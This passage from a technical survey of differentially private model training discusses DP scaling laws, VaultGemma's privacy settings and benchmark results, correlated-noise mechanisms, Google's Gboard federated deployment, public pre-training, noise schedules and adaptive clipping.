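The two noise regimes help explain why extra computation helps only up to a point. At first, it can go into a larger batch, which lowers the noise-batch ratio. Once σ is well above 1, a larger batch no longer lowers the ratio, and extra steps raise it. After that, only more data or a larger ε lowers the ratio.

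McKenna and colleagues cite a rule from Ponomareva and colleagues that returns start to diminish at a batch size of roughly n·√(ε/T). For the three rows with ε = 4, this gives about 25,000, 190,000 and 900,000, close to the best batch sizes in the table. At ε = 1, the rule's values are too high, by nearly a factor of two in the last case.

Increasing the amount of data reduced the loss more than increasing ε by the same factor. Across all results, using ten times as many sequences had about the same effect as multiplying ε by 16. For example, one million sequences at ε = 64 gave a loss of 2.82, almost the same as ten million at ε = 4. Raising ε may reduce the loss less because it lowers σ only slowly when σ is small.

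These predictions include only the benefit that more data brings by lowering the noise. The actual runs made less than one pass over their text, while many of the predicted runs would reuse each record hundreds of times. McKenna and colleagues point out that their method best fits a setting where a limited number of people each supply endless new text. For a small fixed collection of documents, the real loss could be higher than predicted.

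They estimate that training a one-billion-parameter model efficiently would take data from about a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and 10²³ operations.

### VaultGemma

Google used an improved version of this scaling law to plan the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma. On its release, the VaultGemma Team described it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* gives these settings:

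| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| σ | 0.614 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| ε | at most 2 |
| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |

The team chose short sequences to save computation, which it used for larger batches. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. Several other combinations of batch size and training length had similar predicted losses, so these exact values aren't critical.

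The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Each sequence entered about four batches on average, and the model processed roughly 53,000 tokens per parameter, which is well within the range McKenna and colleagues recommend.

VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is well below the advised minimum of 2, and it gives ε = 2 only because the sampling rate is so low, at about 0.00004. The noise-batch ratio is also tiny, at 0.0000012. If ε depended only on the total amount of noise, it would be about 0.14 instead of 2, so VaultGemma is well behind the privacy wall. Doubling both σ and the batch size would give much stronger privacy with the same noise on the average gradient, but it would double the compute for a run that already used 2,048 specialised chips.

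The team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. These are four of the tests, scored in per cent:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
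| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma Team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This is a fair rough summary, although VaultGemma is clearly behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is probably larger than the drop in performance caused by private training, because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

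To test for memorisation, the team took about a million samples from the training data. It gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether the model produced the next 50, exactly or with at most 10% of the text changed. It found no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every non-private Gemma model it tested.

The formal guarantee is narrower than this result might suggest. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. A document that fills three sequences and appears seven times makes up 21 records, and the guarantee of ε = 2 covers only one of them. The memorisation test detects only text that the model repeats almost word for word, so it could miss a fact that the model learned from a document and states in other words.

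## Lowering the harm from noise without loosening epsilon

VaultGemma kept its noise-batch ratio low by using batches of half a million sequences, which few trainers have the compute to do. A tighter accountant helps a little, because a run can then meet the same ε with less noise. Other methods change the training itself so that it loses less accuracy at the same ε.

### Noise that partly cancels

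Instead of drawing independent noise at every step, correlated-noise methods subtract part of the earlier noise again at later steps, which changes how much accumulates in the weights. Wang, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise*, study a simple version. In units of the clipping norm, the noise on the summed gradient at step t is

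ξ_t = κ(Z_t − λZ_(t−1))

Here Z_t is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian numbers, and Z₀ = 0. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous draw that the step cancels. At λ = 0 this is ordinary DP-SGD with σ = κ. At λ = ½, the first three steps look like this:

| Step | Noise added | Noise accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | κZ₁ | κZ₁ |
| 2 | κ(Z₂ − ½Z₁) | κ(½Z₁ + Z₂) |
| 3 | κ(Z₃ − ½Z₂) | κ(½Z₁ + ½Z₂ + Z₃) |

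After three steps, the accumulated noise has variance 1.5κ² in each direction, compared with 3κ² for independent noise of the same scale, but the two runs give different levels of privacy.

Suppose a record appears only in the first batch, with a gradient of length C. After subtracting everything else, an attacker has three numbers along that gradient:

y₁ = 1 + κZ₁

y₂ = κ(Z₂ − ½Z₁)

y₃ = κ(Z₃ − ½Z₂)

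Taken one at a time, only y₁ contains the record, which suggests μ = 1/κ. But y₂ contains some of the noise that hides the record in y₁, so the attacker can combine them:

y₂ + ½y₁ = ½ + κZ₂

y₃ + ½y₂ + ¼y₁ = ¼ + κZ₃

The attacker now has three measurements of the record, of sizes 1, ½ and ¼, each with independent noise. Together they are equivalent to one measurement of size √(1 + ¼ + 1/16) ≈ 1.15, so μ = 1.15/κ. To match the privacy of independent noise, κ must therefore be 1.15σ. The accumulated noise then has standard deviation 1.40σ instead of 1.73σ, a reduction of 19%.

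This is why the privacy analysis has to cover all the steps jointly. In a long run, the measurements have sizes 1, λ, λ² and so on, and together they reveal as much as a single measurement of size 1/√(1 − λ²). At λ = 0.99 and κ = 4, step-by-step accounting would give ε = 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a record that appears once, early in the run, but the true value is about 8.6.

The gain can still be large. In *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) analyze this family for runs in which each record appears once, and find that λ = 1 − 1/√T is close to the best choice for keeping the accumulated noise small. For 10,000 steps, λ = 0.99 and κ ≈ 7.1σ, and the accumulated noise is 10σ instead of 100σ. Patterns that use many earlier steps do even better. They also prove that the privacy guarantee holds when later gradients depend on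 earlier noisy ones, as they do in training. This result applies to Gaussian noise but not to every kind of noise.

### How much noise to cancel

Training corrects some of the noise by itself, so minimizing accumulated noise isn't quite the right goal. In the one-parameter model, each step shrinks old errors by multiplying them by 1 − η. Cancelling noise that would have faded anyway uses up privacy without any benefit.

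In that model, with η = 0.1, s = 1 and each record appearing once, independent noise gives an error floor of 0.053. At the same μ, the best λ is about 0.63, which lowers the floor to 0.023. At λ = 0.99, the floor would be 0.52, about ten times as high as with no cancellation.

Experiments with real networks support this. In *DP-λCGD*, Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) tried many values of λ on image and text classifiers. The best value depended on the task and was consistently lower than the one that minimises the average accumulated error, with 1/(1 − λ) typically two to four times smaller.

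Correlated noise can also require extra memory, because each step needs the earlier noise vectors, and each of those is as large as the set of trainable parameters. Computers generate noise from a short seed, so Kalinin and colleagues regenerate the previous vector instead of storing it, which adds less than 2% to the training time of larger models. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) points out that looking back only one step makes their method less accurate than alternatives that correlate noise over more steps.

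### When correlation beats independent noise

The advantage shrinks when records appear often. With full batches, a record is present at every step, so its traces add up to about 1/(1 − λ) in each measurement. Equal privacy then requires κ ≈ σ/(1 − λ), which cancels the gain. Kalinin and colleagues prove that λ = 0 is the best choice within this family for full batches.

Correlated noise also makes subsampling harder to analyse, because the usual accountants treat the steps of DP-SGD as separate random draws and correlated noise makes the steps dependent on each other. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) proves that one can analyse the steps as if they were independent after conditioning on the earlier outputs. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) uses simulation to give a more precise calculation for balls-in-bins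 sampling.

*Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) finds that correlating the noise helps most when ε is large and training lasts few epochs. The largest improvement reduced the error in the accumulated gradients to a ninth of DP-SGD's. For linear regression, *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) proves that the improvement also depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread across directions.

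Zaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Differential Privacy Optimizers*, a master's thesis, compared the methods on CIFAR-10 over 30 epochs. One of the correlated methods chooses its pattern to keep the accumulated error small, and the other also weights the noise by its effect on convergence. Each figure is the best test accuracy over several settings:

| Noise | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (DP-SGD) | 50% | 56% |
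| Correlated, standard | 45% | 62% |
| Correlated, convergence-aware | 56% | 67% |

The standard method performs worse than DP-SGD at strong privacy, where subsampling helps DP-SGD most. The convergence-aware method performs better than DP-SGD at both privacy levels, which is consistent with the one-parameter model.

Kalinin and colleagues combined correlated noise with subsampling and beat DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 even at ε = ¼. They trained for ten epochs with batches of 128, far smaller than the batches that suit DP-SGD best. De and colleagues had reached 81% accuracy at ε = 8 with independent noise, a large batch and careful tuning. So correlated noise looks most useful to trainers who can't make many passes over the data or can't choose records at random.

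### The Gboard deployment

Random sampling is hard when training on phones. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning to train on what people type. In 2022, Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* announced a Spanish next-word model trained with correlated noise. To Google's knowledge, this was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal differential privacy guarantee.

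In the system Google used until recently, each phone computed its own model update, but only while it was charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server had to take whichever phones were available. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement. Phones upload encrypted training data once, and Google's servers process it inside trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas that release decrypted data only to programs published in advance. Training starts after the uploads arrive, so the program can plan when to use each device's data.

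The plan changes how often a device appears, and how far apart. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on an English language model, at 5,000 rounds with 6,500 devices per round:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most appearances of one device | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between appearances | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier for the same budget | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Both systems use correlated noise, so information about a device remains in later steps each time it takes part in training. If a device takes part less often and at wider intervals, an attacker has less information to combine. The noise multiplier here is the scale of the fresh noise, like κ, rather than the σ that by itself sets the privacy guarantee of a single step.

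Daly and colleagues measure the budget in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Its parameter ρ limits the Rényi divergence of every order α to ρα, and a single Gaussian release has ρ = 1/(2σ²), or μ²/2. The budget in the table is ρ = 0.232.

They then tested English models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best new model had ρ = 0.215, against 0.641 for the production model, adjusted to the same mechanism. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions did not differ meaningfully. Training took three weeks instead of two months. If we treat each run as one Gaussian release, ε falls from about 7.5 to about 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so cutting ρ by about two-thirds cuts ε by a little less than half.

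This is strong evidence because it comes from a real product and compares models at equal quality. However, the models have at most 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model. The published programs let outsiders check how the noise is added, but the protection of the raw data also depends on the hardware, which has known weaknesses. Whoever runs the training can currently see which uploads each round uses. Hiding this may bring further gains, because it would add the benefit of subsampling and lower ρ at the same noise.

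### Public pre-training

A trainer can also keep the same noise level but start from weights where noise does less harm. Fine-tuning tolerates noise better because the total curvature of the loss is lower, so the noise slows training less. Bu and colleagues apply this to pre-training by first training without privacy on a small amount of public data, then switching to a private optimiser for the rest of the data.

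With 10% public data, Bu and colleagues' model reached 41.5% accuracy at ε = 8 on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. After further training without privacy, it reached 55.7% on a dataset of places and 60.0% on one of plants and animals. They describe these results as on par with standard pre-training and well above earlier private models. Training with no public data can give much worse results. Bu and colleagues also cite a GPT-2 model whose text scored 65.7 without privacy and 15.5 at ε = 3 on a measure of overlap with human-written references.

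"Public" data may not be harmless. Bu and colleagues themselves warn that web data can include faces, addresses, phone numbers and copyrighted text, even after filtering, and that a model may reproduce them. The ε of the private stage doesn't cover any of this. A company could pre-train on its own unpublished data instead, but then nobody else could reproduce the model, and the people in that data would still have no privacy guarantee. Pre-training on 10% public data leaves fewer people unprotected than pre-training on only public data, but it still leaves some.

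### Training fewer parameters

Like LoRA, fine-tuning only the last layer or only the bias terms reduces d, the number of directions that receive noise. Training 1% of the parameters makes the noise vector a tenth as long, while σ and the noise in each remaining direction stay the same.

The benefit may be smaller than that suggests. If the loss is nearly flat in the directions left out, noise there was already doing little harm, and a model with fewer trainable weights may fit the task less well. According to Bu and colleagues, private fine-tuning comes close to non-private accuracy both with these methods and with all weights trainable. A small d also doesn't make up for a small batch, as Noor and colleagues' LoRA runs showed.

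### Noise schedules

Gradients tend to shrink as training goes on, so the same noise does relatively more damage late in a run. A noise schedule moves noise from late steps to early ones by changing σ along the way. With full batches, the steps combine as

μ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_T²

For example, 100 steps at σ = 10 give μ = 1. Halving σ to 5 for the last ten steps uses 0.4 of μ², so the first 90 need σ ≈ 12.2 to keep the same guarantee. In the one-parameter model with η = 0.1 and s = 1 at σ = 10, this schedule lowers the final squared error from 0.053 to 0.021.

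A falling learning rate does better, giving a final error of 0.01 with σ = 10 throughout and η = 1/t at step t. Once the starting error is gone, no noise schedule with the same μ can achieve a lower error in this model. Some of the benefit of a noise schedule may therefore come from compensating for a learning rate that stays too high.

The evidence from real networks is mixed. The researchers who proposed lowering σ linearly reported better results than with ordinary DP-SGD, but Chilukoti and colleagues found little or no advantage. Their own method lowers σ in steps, and at ε = 1 it raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on MNIST, 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100. But it also changes the clipping, so these gains can't all be attributed to the schedule.

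Falling noise isn't always best in theory either. For full batches, Kalinin and colleagues prove that average error over the whole run is lowest when noise rises during training, though this schedule beats constant noise by only about 6%. They point out that people training models usually care most about the final model, for which more noise at the end is a poor choice.

### Adaptive clipping

Lowering the clipping norm C reduces the noise at the same ε, but it stops helping once clipping shortens most gradients. Adaptive methods adjust C during training to track changes in the gradients' lengths.

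Those lengths are private, so measuring them uses some of the privacy budget. One method that measures them is Esipova and colleagues' remedy for unequal accuracy, which keeps adjusting the threshold that sets its scaling factor. Chilukoti and colleagues found on MNIST that this threshold grew exponentially towards the end of training, which made the scaled gradients extremely small, so their own version lowers the threshold on a fixed schedule.

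Automatic clipping scales every gradient to the same length, so C is no longer a separate setting and no measurement is needed to choose it. Under the one-step formula of Bu and colleagues, it gives the smallest decelerator of any clipping rule with the same sensitivity. But it enlarges very small gradients, which can pull the average away from its true direction. Chilukoti and colleagues tested automatic clipping and three other alternatives, and found that accuracy and fairness were similar to those of DP-SGD or worse.

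One method in Zaki's benchmark takes the part of each gradient that clipping removes and feeds it into later steps. That method had the lowest accuracy of the four optimisers with independent noise, and plain DP-SGD had the highest. So far, the evidence supports adaptive clipping more as a way to reduce tuning than as a way to improve accuracy at a given ε.
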